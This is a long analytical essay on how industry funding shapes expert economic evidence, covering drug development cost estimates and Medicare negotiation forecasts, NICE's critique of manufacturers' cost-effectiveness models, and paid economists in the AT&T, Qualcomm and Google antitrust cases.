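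DiMasi, Hansen and Grabowski (2005) replied in the same journal under the same title. They thought the last objection confused drugs with products, since many of the other approvals were for new dosages or combinations of medicines that had been on sale for decades. They answered the complaint that they ignored tax breaks by saying they had labeled their figures as pre-tax, and that research tax credits came to only about 2 percent of large firms' research spending. Firms that declined the survey had said that finding old records was too much work.

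The Tufts researchers' answer to the concern that companies might inflate their figures is less convincing. They wrote that firms had little reason to invent figures because everyone familiar with drug development already knows it is expensive, but the dispute was over how expensive. Checks against outside data are better evidence. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment, which then advised Congress on science, tested the 1991 study against other data. It raised the possibility that companies might inflate their answers, but it judged the cash estimates "reasonably accurate." For the 2016 study, the researchers multiplied their cash cost per drug by the number of drugs the industry had won approval for, and found that this explained 57 percent of the research spending reported by the industry's trade association. They concluded that their estimate was, if anything, low. This test would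 catch a wildly inflated figure, because it would imply more research spending than the industry reported, but a moderately inflated one would pass. A 2010 study by Adams and Brantner, which used public data on company spending, gives the Tufts estimates stronger support. It put the cost at $1.2 billion in 2000 dollars, well above the Tufts figure of $802 million.

Knowledge Ecology International, a group that campaigns on access to medicines, has asked only for the number of patients in the trials and the cost per patient, not the full data. It says the Tufts researchers have refused. The industry's trade association published an average cost of $36,500 per patient. At that rate, the $255 million for phase III would pay for about 7,000 patients, but the group says most cancer drugs are approved after trials with a few hundred or a few thousand. Testing in several diseases at once could explain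 part of the gap, since drugs approved in 2014 had been tested in an average of 5.3 diseases. Publishing the average number of patients and the average cost per patient would do much to resolve the discrepancy, and need not identify any company.

The timing of the release made the figure even harder to check. Tufts CSDD announced it at a press briefing on November 18, 2014, with slides and a note on its methods, but the journal article did not appear until February 2016. Before then, the Union for Affordable Cancer Treatment, a patients' group, wrote to DiMasi asking for the study and the names of those who had paid for it and for the press event. IP-Watch (2015) published the letter. DiMasi replied in detail and the center posted both letters, but by then the figure had been circulating for months.

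### An estimate from public filings

American companies listed on the stock market must file audited accounts, and some of these break out research spending by drug. *Estimated Research and Development Investment Needed to Bring a New Medicine to Market* (Wouters, McKee and Luyten, 2020) uses these filings to estimate development costs. Of the 355 new drugs that US regulators approved from 2009 to 2018, 63 had usable figures, from 47 companies. The paper follows the same steps as the Tufts study, with the same 10.5 percent cost of capital, and first reported a median of $985 million. In 2022 the researchers corrected this to $1,142 million because an academic study they had relied on overstated the success rate for drugs entering phase II (35 percent instead of 21 percent). They had preferred that study partly because earlier success rates came from researchers with industry ties. Its independence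 did not prevent the error, but because the data were public, readers could see how the error had affected the result.

News reports often set this median of about $1 billion against the Tufts $2.6 billion, which overstates the disagreement. The Tufts figure is a mean, and a few very expensive drugs pull a mean up. The mean in Wouters and colleagues is $1,559 million in 2018 dollars, and the Tufts mean in the same dollars is about $2.8 billion. That leaves a gap of roughly $1.2 billion. They recalculated their mean with one assumption changed at a time:

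| Change to the calculation | Mean cost per approved drug |
|---|---|
| None | $1,559 million |
| Cost of capital of 7 percent | $1,352 million |
| No cost of capital | $1,032 million |
| Success rate of 9.6 percent instead of 13.8 | $2,060 million |
| Tufts share for early research, except for drugs a company bought from another | $2,123 million |
| Tufts share for early research, all drugs | $2,601 million |

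The cost of capital explains none of the gap, because both teams used the same rate. Differences in success rates explain some of it. The largest factor is research done before human trials, which Tufts put at 42.9 percent of the capitalized total. Applying that share to all 63 drugs nearly closes the gap. Wouters and colleagues had direct figures on early research for 19 drugs, with a median share of only 9.6 percent. That figure is almost certainly too low, because companies often don't assign the cost of finding a drug to that drug. The Tufts share came from total budgets, which include that cost, but only for the ten firms that responded. The true share is probably between the two, but we can't determine the exact share from either data set.

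The samples also differ. Large companies often report only their total research spending, so the sample drawn from filings favors smaller firms, which may run leaner operations. Rare-disease drugs make up 49 percent of that sample, compared with 41 percent of all approvals, although a difference of that size could be chance. *Estimating the clinical cost of drug development for orphan versus non-orphan drugs* put the cost of human trials per approval at $291 million for rare-disease drugs and $412 million for others. The Tufts sample favors large firms. An average for the whole industry would need both small and large firms, and Tufts CSDD is now collecting data for a new estimate that will include small ones.

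*Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (2024) gave an even lower estimate. Its model uses the number of patients in each trial and the cost per patient, the two figures Knowledge Ecology International had asked Tufts for. The mean cost per drug was $173 million, or $516 million including failures and $879 million including both failures and the cost of capital.

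Kenneth Frazier, then chief executive of the drug maker Merck, wrote in an editorial accompanying the 2020 study that its results were "quite sensitive" to the assumed chance of success. He was right, and the figure his industry prefers is also sensitive to that assumption.

### Medicare negotiation and the forecasts of lost drugs

None of these estimates shows what a government should pay for a particular medicine. Once a drug exists, the research money has already been spent, and the company will charge what buyers will pay. Among 60 recent drugs, research spending did not explain the differences in list prices. In another editorial on the 2020 study, the economist David Cutler argued that true breakthroughs seem to be worth their cost and that many drugs with marginal benefits seem overpriced. He relied on cost-effectiveness studies, which can also have sponsorship bias.

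Research cost matters more for medicines that do not exist yet. If a drug costs $2.6 billion to develop, a company needs to expect sales of at least that much before it starts, and a law that cuts sales will stop some projects. The industry's best argument in the fight over Medicare, the federal health program mainly for people over 65, was therefore a forecast that companies would never develop some drugs.

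Since 2003, the law had barred Medicare from negotiating with manufacturers over the prices of drugs that patients collect at a pharmacy. A House bill would have allowed these negotiations and tied American prices to those in other rich countries. In September 2021, three Democrats joined Republicans to block the plan in committee, saying it would damage research, and Democratic leaders narrowed it. Tomas Philipson, a University of Chicago economist who had been acting chair of President Trump's Council of Economic Advisers, and a colleague then forecast that the narrower bill would cut drug revenue by 12 percent through 2039. Based on an average from earlier studies, they assumed that each 1 percent of lost revenue reduces research spending by about 1.5 percent. They estimated that the bill would therefore cut research spending by 18.5 percent, or $663 billion, and result in 135 fewer new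 drugs.

The Congressional Budget Office, which had used earlier Tufts estimates, forecast that the law as passed would lead to about 13 fewer new drugs over 30 years, out of about 1,300. Philipson's forecast amounts to more than fifteen times as many lost drugs a year. The forecasts differ on how much revenue companies would lose and how much research would fall as a result. Philipson applied one ratio to the whole industry's revenue. The budget office modeled companies deciding before each trial phase whether expected sales still justified the remaining cost. Few drugs sell enough for Medicare to negotiate their prices, and a drug already in late trials is usually worth finishing.

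The cost of capital also weakens the case for the larger forecast. Under the law, lower prices for pills take effect about nine years after approval. Discounted at 10.5 percent a year, a dollar of sales lost then is worth about 41 cents at approval, and about 20 cents seven years earlier, when the company is deciding whether to begin trials. The high rate that makes the Tufts estimate so large also makes late price cuts matter less to that decision. Investors may be more nervous than this calculation implies, and a small biotechnology firm that depends on outside funding could feel the effect sooner.

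Congress funds the budget office. Philipson had earlier co-founded Precision Health Economics, a consultancy that worked for drug makers, so he has a conflict of interest whether or not a company paid for this forecast. But his assumption that research rises and falls with revenue is standard, and the budget office makes it too. Nobody can count the drugs that companies did not develop, so neither forecast is likely to be tested conclusively.

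Democrats passed the law, the Inflation Reduction Act, in August 2022 without any Republican votes, despite the larger forecast. But the law protects new drugs. Medicare can negotiate only over older drugs without generic competition, chosen from those it spends most on. Negotiated prices start about nine years after approval for pills and thirteen for biologics, which are medicines made from living cells. Drugs for a single rare disease are exempt. The party's narrow majorities and the objections of a few of its own members probably explain this caution better than either forecast. The first ten negotiated prices took effect in January 2026.

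The argument that the law would lead to fewer new drugs had more success after it passed. In July 2025 Congress widened the exemption to cover medicines that treat several rare diseases, starting with the prices for 2028. In April 2025 President Trump had signed an order asking Congress to end the law's different treatment of pills and biologics, which drug makers call the "pill penalty," and members of both parties introduced a bill to give pills the same thirteen years as biologics. Philipson had supported this claim with a 2023 forecast that the law would hit pills especially hard. In May 2025 Trump also ordered his officials to press companies to match the lower prices of other rich countries, an idea House Democrats had dropped in 2021. Pfizer signed the first agreement that September.

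The 2022 law also gave the government some of the data behind the old dispute. When Medicare selects a drug, the manufacturer must report what it spent on research and development and how much of that it has recovered. Medicare's negotiators can therefore see the kind of figures that Tufts collected in confidence, but they too must keep the proprietary details confidential.

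## Public drug purchasing: cost-effectiveness models supplied by manufacturers

England's National Health Service (NHS) has a limited budget, so when a company brings out a new medicine, it needs to know how much extra health the extra money would buy. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), a public body, works this out for each drug, without counting the cost of developing it. If NICE recommends a medicine, the NHS normally has to fund it within three months, so a recommendation is very valuable to the manufacturer. The manufacturer also supplies most of the evidence, including the economic model that produces the answer.

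### Quality-adjusted life years

NICE measures health in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A year in full health counts as 1, and a year with an illness counts as less, depending on how patients describe their condition and how the public rates it. Suppose patients on the existing treatment live for two years at a quality of 0.5, which is 1 QALY, and cost the NHS £10,000 each. Patients on a new drug live for three years at 0.6, which is 1.8 QALYs, and cost £34,000 each.

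cost per QALY gained = extra cost ÷ extra QALYs = £24,000 ÷ 0.8 = £30,000

NICE usually accepts a drug if this figure falls within or below a range, which *Systematic review of cost-effectiveness analyses of weight loss interventions for knee osteoarthritis* gives as £25,000 to £35,000.

The weak point in the example is the assumption that patients live for three years. The company's trial might have followed them for only one year, so someone has to forecast the other two. If patients live for two and a half years at the same total cost, the gain falls to 0.5 QALYs and the cost per QALY rises to £48,000, although the trial results are the same.

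### Submission and critique

NICE begins by consulting on the scope of the appraisal, which sets out the patients it will cover and the existing treatments it will compare with the drug. The company then has to submit an economic model and a systematic review of the clinical and cost evidence. Under NICE's appraisal manual (2022), the company should identify every relevant study it knows of and include the full reports of unpublished ones. The rule guards against selective publication, but it relies on the company to list its own studies.

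A manufacturer's model is often a spreadsheet that moves simulated patients between health states and adds up their costs and quality of life. *Trastuzumab Deruxtecan for Treating HER2-Positive Unresectable or Metastatic Breast Cancer* (Houten, Fleeman et al., 2023) describes one that the drug maker Daiichi Sankyo built in Excel. It had four states, from stable disease on treatment to death, and simulated 40 years in weekly steps.

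An independent academic group, which NICE calls an external assessment group (formerly an evidence review group), then checks the model for errors and for departures from NICE's rules. The group questions the company, asks doctors whether the model's assumptions match their practice, and reruns the model with different assumptions. Its report goes to a standing committee whose members come from the NHS, universities, life sciences companies and the general public. Two company representatives, usually a health economist and a medical expert, can answer the committee's questions and correct factual errors in a session that the public may observe. The committee discusses confidential material in private. NICE publishes the committee papers with confidential parts redacted, and usually issues draft guidance for comment before the committee finalizes its recommendation.

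Adversarial review of this kind needs a critic who has the working model, not just the company's summary of its results, and who gains nothing if the company succeeds. It also needs an agency that can refuse the company's request. A company that can't justify an assumption to NICE may lose its sale, so doubt counts against the company. The Federal Communications Commission had similar power over the telephone companies' cost models but eventually wrote its own, while NICE normally keeps the company's model and changes parts of it.

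John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor who studies bias in medical research, answered a question about adversarial collaboration at a 2025 conference on economics and competition. He liked the idea but warned that in some situations no adversaries are left (Ioannidis 2025). NICE does not have to rely on volunteers, because public money pays for an adversary.

### What the review groups change

*The type and impact of Evidence Review Group (ERG) exploratory analyses* (Carroll, Kaltenthaler and Hill-McManus, 2017) covers 100 appraisals from 2009 to 2014. In one, for the lung cancer drug pemetrexed, the company estimated a cost of £33,732 per quality-adjusted life year. The review group found an arithmetic mistake in the share of patients who would go on to two other drugs, but correcting it raised the figure only to £33,817. The group also disagreed with several other parts of the model, and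 its changes together raised the drug's extra cost by 35 percent and cut its extra health benefit by 2 percent, bringing the estimate to £47,239. NICE's usual upper limit at the time was £30,000, so the company's estimate was slightly over it and the group's was far over.

In the appraisal of rivaroxaban, which prevents strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat, the company estimated that the drug cost £18,883 per QALY compared with warfarin, the old standard treatment. The review group ran 21 analyses of that comparison and produced estimates as high as £62,568. In its draft guidance, the committee rejected the company's estimates and accepted that the true figure could be as high as the group's. After the company did new analyses, the committee decided that the most plausible figure lay between £2,870, which came from those analyses, and £29,500, and that the NHS could reasonably pay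 for the drug. The company had to produce better evidence because of the critique, but it also got a second attempt, and the low end of the final range was well below its original estimate.

Most disagreements were about judgment. The groups made new calculations in 93 reports. They fixed errors in 35 percent of these, corrected departures from NICE's rules in 18 percent, and tested a different but defensible assumption in 89 percent. A committee needs someone to point out such alternatives, because a model without errors can still use the assumption most favorable to the manufacturer at every step.

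The committees issued draft guidance in 81 of the 100 appraisals. Only 14 of the drafts were favorable, but at least 53 of the 81 drugs were eventually recommended, some for a narrower group of patients. The groups' calculations clearly influenced 72 percent of the drafts that could have drawn on them and 47 percent of the final decisions. The University of Sheffield and University of York teams that extracted these data had carried out nearly a third of the reviews themselves, so they had some interest in finding that reviews matter. But they counted influence only where a committee explicitly cited a group's calculation, which probably missed cases where the group had prompted the company's later work.

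### Industry funding and favorable ratios

In *Bias in published cost effectiveness studies* (BMJ, 2006), Bell, Urbach and colleagues looked for sponsorship bias in 494 studies from before 2002, which contained 1,433 estimates of cost per QALY. The median estimate was $13,083 in studies with industry funding and $27,400 in studies with other funding. After adjusting for study quality, location and other factors, they found that industry funding multiplied the odds of an estimate below $20,000 by 2.1 and the odds of one below $50,000 by 3.2. People often describe the $20,000 result as "twice as likely," which overstates it. If 45 of every 100 independent estimates were below $20,000, multiplying the odds by 2.1 would give about 63 of every 100 for industry, not 90.

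Feng Xie and Ting Zhou reexamined the question in 2022 using a registry of several thousand studies, and also found that industry funding roughly doubled the odds of a favorable cost-effectiveness ratio. Both teams used the same registry, so the second study includes some of the same data as the first. The Tufts center that maintains the registry is separate from the one that estimates development costs.

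Neither study can explain the pattern. Companies may pay mainly for studies of drugs they already expect to be good value, which would not be bias. They may also hold back unfavorable results or choose generous assumptions. In the 2006 study, higher-quality analyses were less likely to report a ratio below $20,000, which suggests that assumptions matter. However, a third of the studies listed no funding source.

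Comparing two estimates for the same drug rules out the first explanation. *Comparing estimates of cost effectiveness* (Miners, Garau and Fidan, 2005) did this for NICE's early appraisals, in which university groups produced their own economic evaluations alongside the companies'. The companies' estimates were significantly lower. In Canada, *Comparing Manufacturer Submitted and Pan-Canadian Oncology Drug Review Reanalysed Incremental Cost-Effectiveness Ratios* covered 73 uses of cancer drugs. The companies' estimates averaged $134,241 per QALY, while the official reviewers' low and high estimates averaged $166,382 and $365,018. Only 19 of the companies' estimates fell within the reviewers' range.

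Ball, Levine and colleagues (2022) found in *Appraisals by Health Technology Assessment Agencies of Economic Evaluations* that, for 36 uses of cancer drugs, NICE's reviews raised the average estimated cost per QALY from about $66,000 to $113,000 and lowered the average estimated health gain from 1.17 QALYs to 0.68. Both changed by a factor of about 1.7, so the dispute seems to have been almost entirely about how much the drugs help patients rather than what they cost.

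The reviewers' figures are also estimates, and they may err in the opposite direction because the reviewers' job is to find fault. A company that expects reviewers to raise its estimate has a reason to start low, so part of the gap between the two figures may come from bargaining.

### Confidential discounts

NICE recommended 94 percent of the uses in the study by Ball and colleagues, even though reviews nearly doubled their estimated cost per QALY. Australia's agency recommended 53 percent when it assessed the same drugs. Price cuts probably explain part of NICE's high rate. In 23 of the 100 appraisals that Carroll and colleagues studied, companies offered a discount after the draft guidance, and in 15 of those the recommendation became more favorable.

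These discounts are usually secret. The estimates NICE relies on include them, as *Establishing a reasonable price for an orphan drug* explains, so outsiders often can't know the figure that decided the case. NICE blacked out the QALY results for 42 percent of the cancer uses. Even the company's representatives may not see the part of the review that uses a competitor's secret price.

The documents for esketamine, a nasal spray for depression that other drugs have not helped, show some of what the public can see. NICE published slides listing the assumptions that its committee had rejected. Janssen, the manufacturer, wanted the model to count deaths prevented by the drug, but its trials had excluded people at acute risk of suicide. The committee also noted that the model left out what the NHS would have to spend to start offering the drug. NICE's *final appraisal determination document* gives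 the list price, £163 for a 28-milligram dose, and mentions a commercial arrangement that would have applied if NICE had recommended the drug, but it omits the terms.

There is a good argument for keeping the discounts secret. Other countries look at English prices when they negotiate their own, so a company will give England a larger discount if nobody else can see it. But without seeing the discount, an outside economist can follow the whole argument over a model and still be unable to check the conclusion.

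Critiquing a manufacturer's model cannot stop the British government from raising the limit that NICE applies to the result. Drug companies had long complained that £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY was too low, and in December 2025 the government agreed to raise the range to £25,000 to £35,000 as part of a deal with the Trump administration on drug prices and tariffs. A drug that costs £33,000 per QALY now falls inside the range with no change to its model.

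### Company data and the company's model

A review group can change a model's assumptions, but it can't run a trial that the company chose not to run. Trastuzumab deruxtecan treats breast tumors that carry large amounts of a protein called HER2. The main evidence for it in 2020 came from 184 patients who all received the drug, with no comparison group. Half had been in the study for less than about eleven months, and only 25 had died, yet the model had to forecast survival for decades. The company compared its patients with those in older trials of other drugs, giving more weight to its own patients who resembled those in the older trials. It could not adjust for HER2 status or earlier treatment with HER2 drugs, which the review group considered two of the most important factors.

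The company estimated a cost of £47,230 per QALY, and the highest of the review group's own scenarios was £78,142. In their review, Houten and colleagues advised the committee not to rely on either set of results. In May 2021 the committee refused routine funding but made the drug available through the Cancer Drugs Fund, which can pay for a medicine while the company collects more data. This was sensible, but the NHS began paying for the drug before anyone had shown how much longer patients would live on it.

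Companies control most of this kind of evidence. Ioannidis reported that industry sponsored about two-thirds of the most-cited clinical trials from 2019 to 2022. He also reported that independent researchers needed fifteen years to obtain and reanalyze the data from one trial of antidepressants in adolescents. They found that the drugs were neither effective nor safe, contrary to the original paper. NICE is better placed because it can demand unpublished study reports, but only for drugs that a company wants it to approve.

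NICE also depends on how the company sets up the problem. In the early appraisals the university groups could build their own models, but in the procedure NICE now uses most often, they start from the company's model and will naturally spend more time on its numbers than on what the company left out. NICE limits this by fixing the patients and comparison treatments in the scope beforehand. The groups can also bring in outside evidence. *Venetoclax for Treating Chronic Lymphocytic Leukaemia* describes how the group replaced the company's survival estimates for patients who did not get the drug, then tested its own choice against data that Janssen had submitted to NICE for a different leukemia drug. An agency that appraises every company's products can check one company's submission against another's in a way that a single outside critic can't.

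This work takes skilled people, and only nine groups shared it in the 2009–2014 appraisals. In reports where they made new calculations, they made about eight and a half on average, and one report had 29. According to NICE's *Involvement and participation*, public research money formerly paid for the groups through the National Institute for Health Research. NICE sought new contracts in 2024 through its *External Assessment Group Framework*. Since 2019 it has also charged companies for appraisals, so the firms under review help pay for the process but do not choose the reviewers.

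Since 2017 NICE has offered a simpler route, with less checking, for a drug that is likely to work at least as well as one it already recommends, at a similar or lower cost. *Clinical similarity in cost-comparison evaluations* explains that the company then only has to compare costs and resource use, without a full model. This is reasonable if the drug really is similar, but a critic should test that claim. After a consultation, NICE reported that companies were keen to control the choice between this route and a full appraisal.

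## Antitrust: paid experts and funded scholars

NICE pays an independent group to critique a manufacturer's economic model. In an American antitrust case, the other side's economist provides the critique, and a judge who usually has no training in economics chooses between the two economists. Cross-examination provides some of the scrutiny that NICE's review groups do, but only for economists who testify.

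Companies with antitrust problems can employ economists, hire them as consultants or fund their academic work. Hal Varian, formerly a Berkeley professor, was Google's chief economist for about two decades. In-house economists at technology companies mostly design auctions, set prices and run experiments, and a court sees that work only if the other side demands it. The economists who testify are usually consultants. Dennis Carlton, a University of Chicago professor who works through the consultancy Compass Lexecon, has earned over $100 million this way, according to the Open Markets Institute's *Should we break up the tech giants?* The judge knows who pays these witnesses. Other academics and some university centers take a company's grants or fees and publish under the university's name, and their readers may not know about the money.

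### AT&T and Time Warner

In November 2017 the Justice Department sued to stop AT&T from buying Time Warner for about $85 billion. AT&T owned the satellite television service DirecTV, and Time Warner owned the Turner channels, including CNN and TNT. The department feared that the merged company would charge other television distributors more for those channels.

The Justice Department's expert, Carl Shapiro of Berkeley, used the Nash bargaining model, in which two sides split the gain from a deal equally, so the price depends on what each would lose if the talks failed. Suppose a cable company with a million subscribers fails to agree with Turner and loses its channels. One subscriber in ten leaves, and 30 percent of those, or 30,000 households, switch to DirecTV, which earns $50 a month from each. After the merger, that $1.5 million a month would go to Turner's owner, which would therefore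 lose less from a blackout and could raise its price by half that amount, or 75 cents per subscriber per month. If only one subscriber in twenty would leave, the increase is about 38 cents.

Shapiro also accepted that the merger would save AT&T's customers $352 million a year, because DirecTV would no longer pay Turner's markup. After subtracting these savings, he estimated that the average customer's bill would rise 27 cents a month. This increase was a small difference between two larger amounts, so moderate changes to the inputs could turn the harm into a benefit.

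Judge Richard Leon rejected the estimate in June 2018, mainly because of its inputs. The share of subscribers who would leave came partly from a study he did not trust, which consultants had prepared for Charter, a cable company that competed with AT&T. He also faulted the model for leaving out Turner's long-term contracts, which fixed many of its fees for years. The model also left out Turner's offer to distributors, made a week after the lawsuit was filed, of seven years of arbitration over prices with no blackouts in the meantime.

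Carlton, testifying for the companies, studied earlier mergers between channel owners and distributors, such as Comcast's purchase of NBCUniversal in 2011, and found no sign that channel prices had risen. The government objected that regulators had attached conditions to some of those mergers, including arbitration. Leon still gave more weight to Carlton's evidence from actual mergers than to Shapiro's prediction, and an appeals court upheld his ruling in February 2019.

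The trial was a good test of the model's inputs, because Shapiro had to defend each one under oath against economists who had his data and wanted to find mistakes. But a court can't observe the same industry with and without the merger. Even afterward, an effect of 27 cents would be hard to find in bills that often exceeded $100 a month. The arbitration offer also changed the situation Shapiro had modeled. In November 2018, Time Warner's HBO channel became unavailable on Dish, a rival satellite service. The Justice Department said this was consistent with its prediction, while HBO blamed Dish. AT&T had separated from both DirecTV and the Time Warner business by 2022, so nobody will see the long-run effect.

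### The surcharge theory against Qualcomm

Shapiro used another Nash bargaining model when he testified for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) against Qualcomm in January 2019. Qualcomm sells modem chips, which connect phones to the cellular network, and owns patents that every phone maker needs. It had promised cellular standards bodies that it would license these patents on fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms. It sold chips only to phone makers that had already bought a patent license, a policy known as "no license, no chips." From 2006 to 2016 it had over 90 percent of the market for one type of modem chip.

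The FTC said that phone makers could not do without Qualcomm's chips and therefore accepted inflated patent royalties, which they paid even on phones with a rival's chip. Suppose the patents are worth $5 per phone, a chip costs $20 to make, and Qualcomm sells its chip for $30. A phone maker then pays Qualcomm $35 in total. A rival that sells its chip at cost can bring the total down to $25, so it can undercut Qualcomm by up to $10. If Qualcomm raises the royalty to $13 and cuts its chip price to $22, its own customers still pay $35, but a phone maker using the rival's chip pays at least $33, so the rival can undercut Qualcomm by only $2.

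Qualcomm's expert, Professor Aviv Nevo, answered that the royalty was "chip neutral." In *FTC v. Qualcomm*, Cornerstone Research, a consultancy that supported him, summarizes his argument that a phone maker owes the same royalty whichever chip it buys, so the royalty cannot affect its choice. In the example, the royalty is indeed 13 on both phones. The FTC replied that Qualcomm collects the royalty itself and can return it to its own customers through a cheaper chip, which a rival can't do.

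Judge Lucy Koh ruled for the FTC in May 2019. A three-judge Ninth Circuit panel unanimously reversed her in *Federal Trade Commission v. Qualcomm Incorporated* (2020). The panel adopted the neutrality argument and held that patent law governs whether a royalty is reasonable. It did not count harm to phone makers, because they were Qualcomm's customers, not its competitors. It said a low chip price would be unlawful only if it were below cost, and Koh had found that Qualcomm charged monopoly prices.

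The appeals court therefore did not decide whether the royalties were inflated, which was the main factual dispute between the economists. Cotter (2020), in *Two Errors in the Ninth Circuit's Qualcomm Opinion*, argued that the judges had failed to understand how Qualcomm's conduct in patent licensing affected competition in chips. The judges had evidence that rivals could enter, since Intel and MediaTek had both begun to compete successfully around 2015. But by the time they ruled, Intel had been unable to produce the chips Apple needed and had sold its modem business to Apple for $1 billion, according to MacRumors' *FTC Abandons Antitrust Lawsuit Against Qualcomm* (2021). Intel's exit may show that Qualcomm's practices had weakened a rival, or only that Qualcomm made better chips.

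The full court declined to rehear the case, and the FTC dropped it in March 2021. ITPro's *FTC abandons Qualcomm antitrust case* reported that one FTC official still thought the appeals court had erred. The government had been divided over the case. Before Koh ruled, the Justice Department made a filing urging her to hold a hearing on the remedy, which WilmerHale's *The FTC's Qualcomm Case Reveals Concerning Divide with DOJ on Patent Hold-Up* (2019) called an unusual step. The department also argued before the appeals court.

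### Undisclosed ties in the Qualcomm case

Both sides paid their trial experts openly. The disputed ties are those of Joshua Wright, a law professor at George Mason University and an FTC commissioner from 2013 to 2015. He ran the university's Global Antitrust Institute, which received $2.9 million from Qualcomm, according to *The Wall Street Journal*. From 2016 to 2019 he also worked for Wilson Sonsini, a law firm that represented Qualcomm in the appeal.

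The FTC's inspector general reported in May 2019 that a former senior official had tried to persuade FTC staff to settle with Qualcomm. The official had met or tried to meet with them at least six times in April and May 2017. Federal law barred the official for life from lobbying the agency on the case because they had worked on it while in office. The Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* (2021) identifies the official as Wright, citing confirmation by Bloomberg Businessweek. The Justice Department declined to prosecute. Wright, Qualcomm and the law school did not respond to the project's requests for comment. The project has interests too, since it belongs to a watchdog group that has taken money from Oracle, a longtime opponent of Google.

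In September 2024, Jonathan Kanter, then head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said in a New York speech that an appeals court had cited a study by a professor whom the defendants had paid. He said the paper had no disclosure, so the judges could not know they were citing advocacy. Kanter named neither the professor nor the case in the speech, *Assistant Attorney General Jonathan Kanter Delivers Remarks*. In an opinion column, Robert Kuttner, co-editor of The American Prospect, identified the professor as Wright and the case as Qualcomm. The column included no reply from Wright.

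The 2020 ruling cites Wright's work several times, but most of that work predates the lawsuit, which the FTC filed in January 2017. Three citations are to an article from 2014, when he was a commissioner (George Mason Law Review, *GMLR Cited by Ninth Circuit in FTC v. Qualcomm Inc*, 2020), and another is to an article from 2010. *Section 2 Mangled* (Ginsburg, Wright and Edwards, 2019), a critique of Koh's decision posted three months after she issued it, comes closest to Kanter's description.

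That citation probably made no difference to the result. The judges used the paper to support their view that Koh was wrong to require Qualcomm to license its patents to rival chip makers, a point the FTC had already conceded. The 2014 article mattered more. In it, Wright argued that a broken licensing promise is a matter for contract and patent law, and the judges called this and similar arguments by other specialists persuasive. They described him as a former FTC commissioner and did not mention his connection to Qualcomm. Readers would want to know about it, even though the article came first and Wright may well have held the same view without any payment.

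Wright and Douglas Ginsburg, a federal appeals judge who also taught at George Mason, had attacked Shapiro's testimony as well. Joseph Kattan and Timothy Muris, two lawyers in private practice, defended it in *The Alignment of Evidence and Economic Theory in FTC v. Qualcomm* (2019). They objected that the critics had avoided the model itself and complained only that it lacked real-world evidence. Ginsburg and Wright replied in *A Bargaining Model v. Reality in FTC v. Qualcomm* (2019) that courts must test such models rigorously against actual markets. That is a reasonable demand, and Leon had applied much the same standard in the AT&T case. *Antitrust IP Scholars Amicus Brief*, which a group of scholars then filed in the appeal, lists the reply among its authorities.

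People on the FTC's side had interests too. Intel, which competed with Qualcomm, filed a brief supporting the surcharge theory, and Kattan had represented Intel in connection with the case, as he disclosed in a note to his article *The Qualcomm Case and National Security*. Still, more than a dozen outside briefs reached the appeals court, and most favored Qualcomm or its arguments, according to USIJ's *Qualcomm Vindicated in Ninth Circuit Reversal of California Court's Antitrust Ruling*. USIJ, an alliance of startups and inventors, had filed one of the briefs.

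### The 2018 hearing on platforms

Experts who speak at a public hearing don't face opposing counsel. In October 2018 the FTC held a panel on the economics of multi-sided platforms, businesses such as Google and Facebook that serve several groups of customers at once. The panel was part of the agency's largest review of corporate concentration in over 20 years. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly, found that all seven economists who spoke had financial ties to large corporations.

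The ties varied widely. Michael Salinger of Boston University advertised that he had led the economics team that helped Google end an earlier FTC investigation. Catherine Tucker of MIT had consulted for Microsoft and Facebook and received a $155,000 research grant from Google. Howard Shelanski was a partner at a law firm that counted Facebook among its clients. By contrast, Katja Seim of Wharton worked for a consultancy that sold analysis to law firms serving big companies. Joseph Farrell of Berkeley worked for a consultancy whose clients included Comcast and AT&T, which were not the kind of platform the panel had met to discuss.

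Their testimony also varied. Salinger praised American enforcers for thinking about Google's innovation, and David Evans, whose firm had worked for Microsoft and Visa, said that whether the platforms were monopolies was "not all that relevant" to antitrust practice. But the institute itself described Shelanski as more enforcement-minded and complained that Farrell offered little besides balanced remarks. It conceded that taking corporate money is not always wrong and asked for more diverse perspectives.

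In 2017, the institute's founders left New America, a think tank that Google helped fund, after they praised a European fine on the company. New America denied that Google had caused their departure.

In a 2024 speech, Kanter attacked what he called an "expertise-buying game," and Panichi and Cropp (2024), in *Antitrust's Big Tobacco moment*, put his charge to Australian regulators and economists. Graeme Samuel, who used to head Australia's competition agency, called the idea that companies had co-opted the profession "rubbish," saying there are plenty of economists. Greg Houston, a consultant, said that some of the best recent ideas in antitrust came from research that interested companies had helped finance, citing the theory of two-sided markets. A card network serves both shoppers and shops, and a higher fee for shops may pay for rewards that attract shoppers, so it can be a mistake to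 judge the fee alone. Visa and Mastercard sponsored some of this research, and the theory is now standard. The Supreme Court relied on it in 2018 when it ruled for American Express, and the appeals judges in Qualcomm's case later compared that case to American Express's.

Houston's example shows why a tie to a sponsor does not refute an argument, and how much sponsors can benefit from a correct theory. Companies do not need to change anybody's mind if they can find economists who already agree with them and help those economists to be heard. Damien Gerardin, a Brussels antitrust lawyer, described a further pressure on experts who testify repeatedly for the same side, who find it difficult to contradict their earlier testimony.

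Company money is common enough in the field that officials who object to it also attend events it supports. Three days before the speech, Kanter's principal deputy spoke at an event that Meta and two economic consultancies helped put on, according to George Washington University Law School's *Bill Kovacic Antitrust Salon* (2024).

### Google's search monopoly

The FTC investigation that Salinger had worked on ended in January 2013 without a lawsuit over search. The Justice Department sued Google in 2020, and in August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly. Google paid Apple, Samsung and others to make its search engine the default on their devices and browsers, and these payments totaled $26.3 billion in 2021.

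Google lost the case even though Kevin Murphy, a prominent University of Chicago economist, testified that its success reflected the quality of its product. The government also had Google's own analyses. In 2020 Google had estimated that losing the default position on Apple devices would reduce its searches there by 60 to 80 percent and its net revenue by $28.2 billion to $32.7 billion. Another internal study found that Google could make its search results significantly worse without losing search revenue, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that rivals were keeping it in check.

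Google's staff had produced these numbers to help the company make decisions, not to persuade a judge. This made them more credible than estimates that either side commissioned for the trial, but outsiders saw them only because the law let the government demand them. The government's first witness was Varian, Google's chief economist. Government lawyers showed him old messages in which he advised colleagues to be careful about words that might interest antitrust regulators. Such advice is common in large companies, but it makes internal records less informative.

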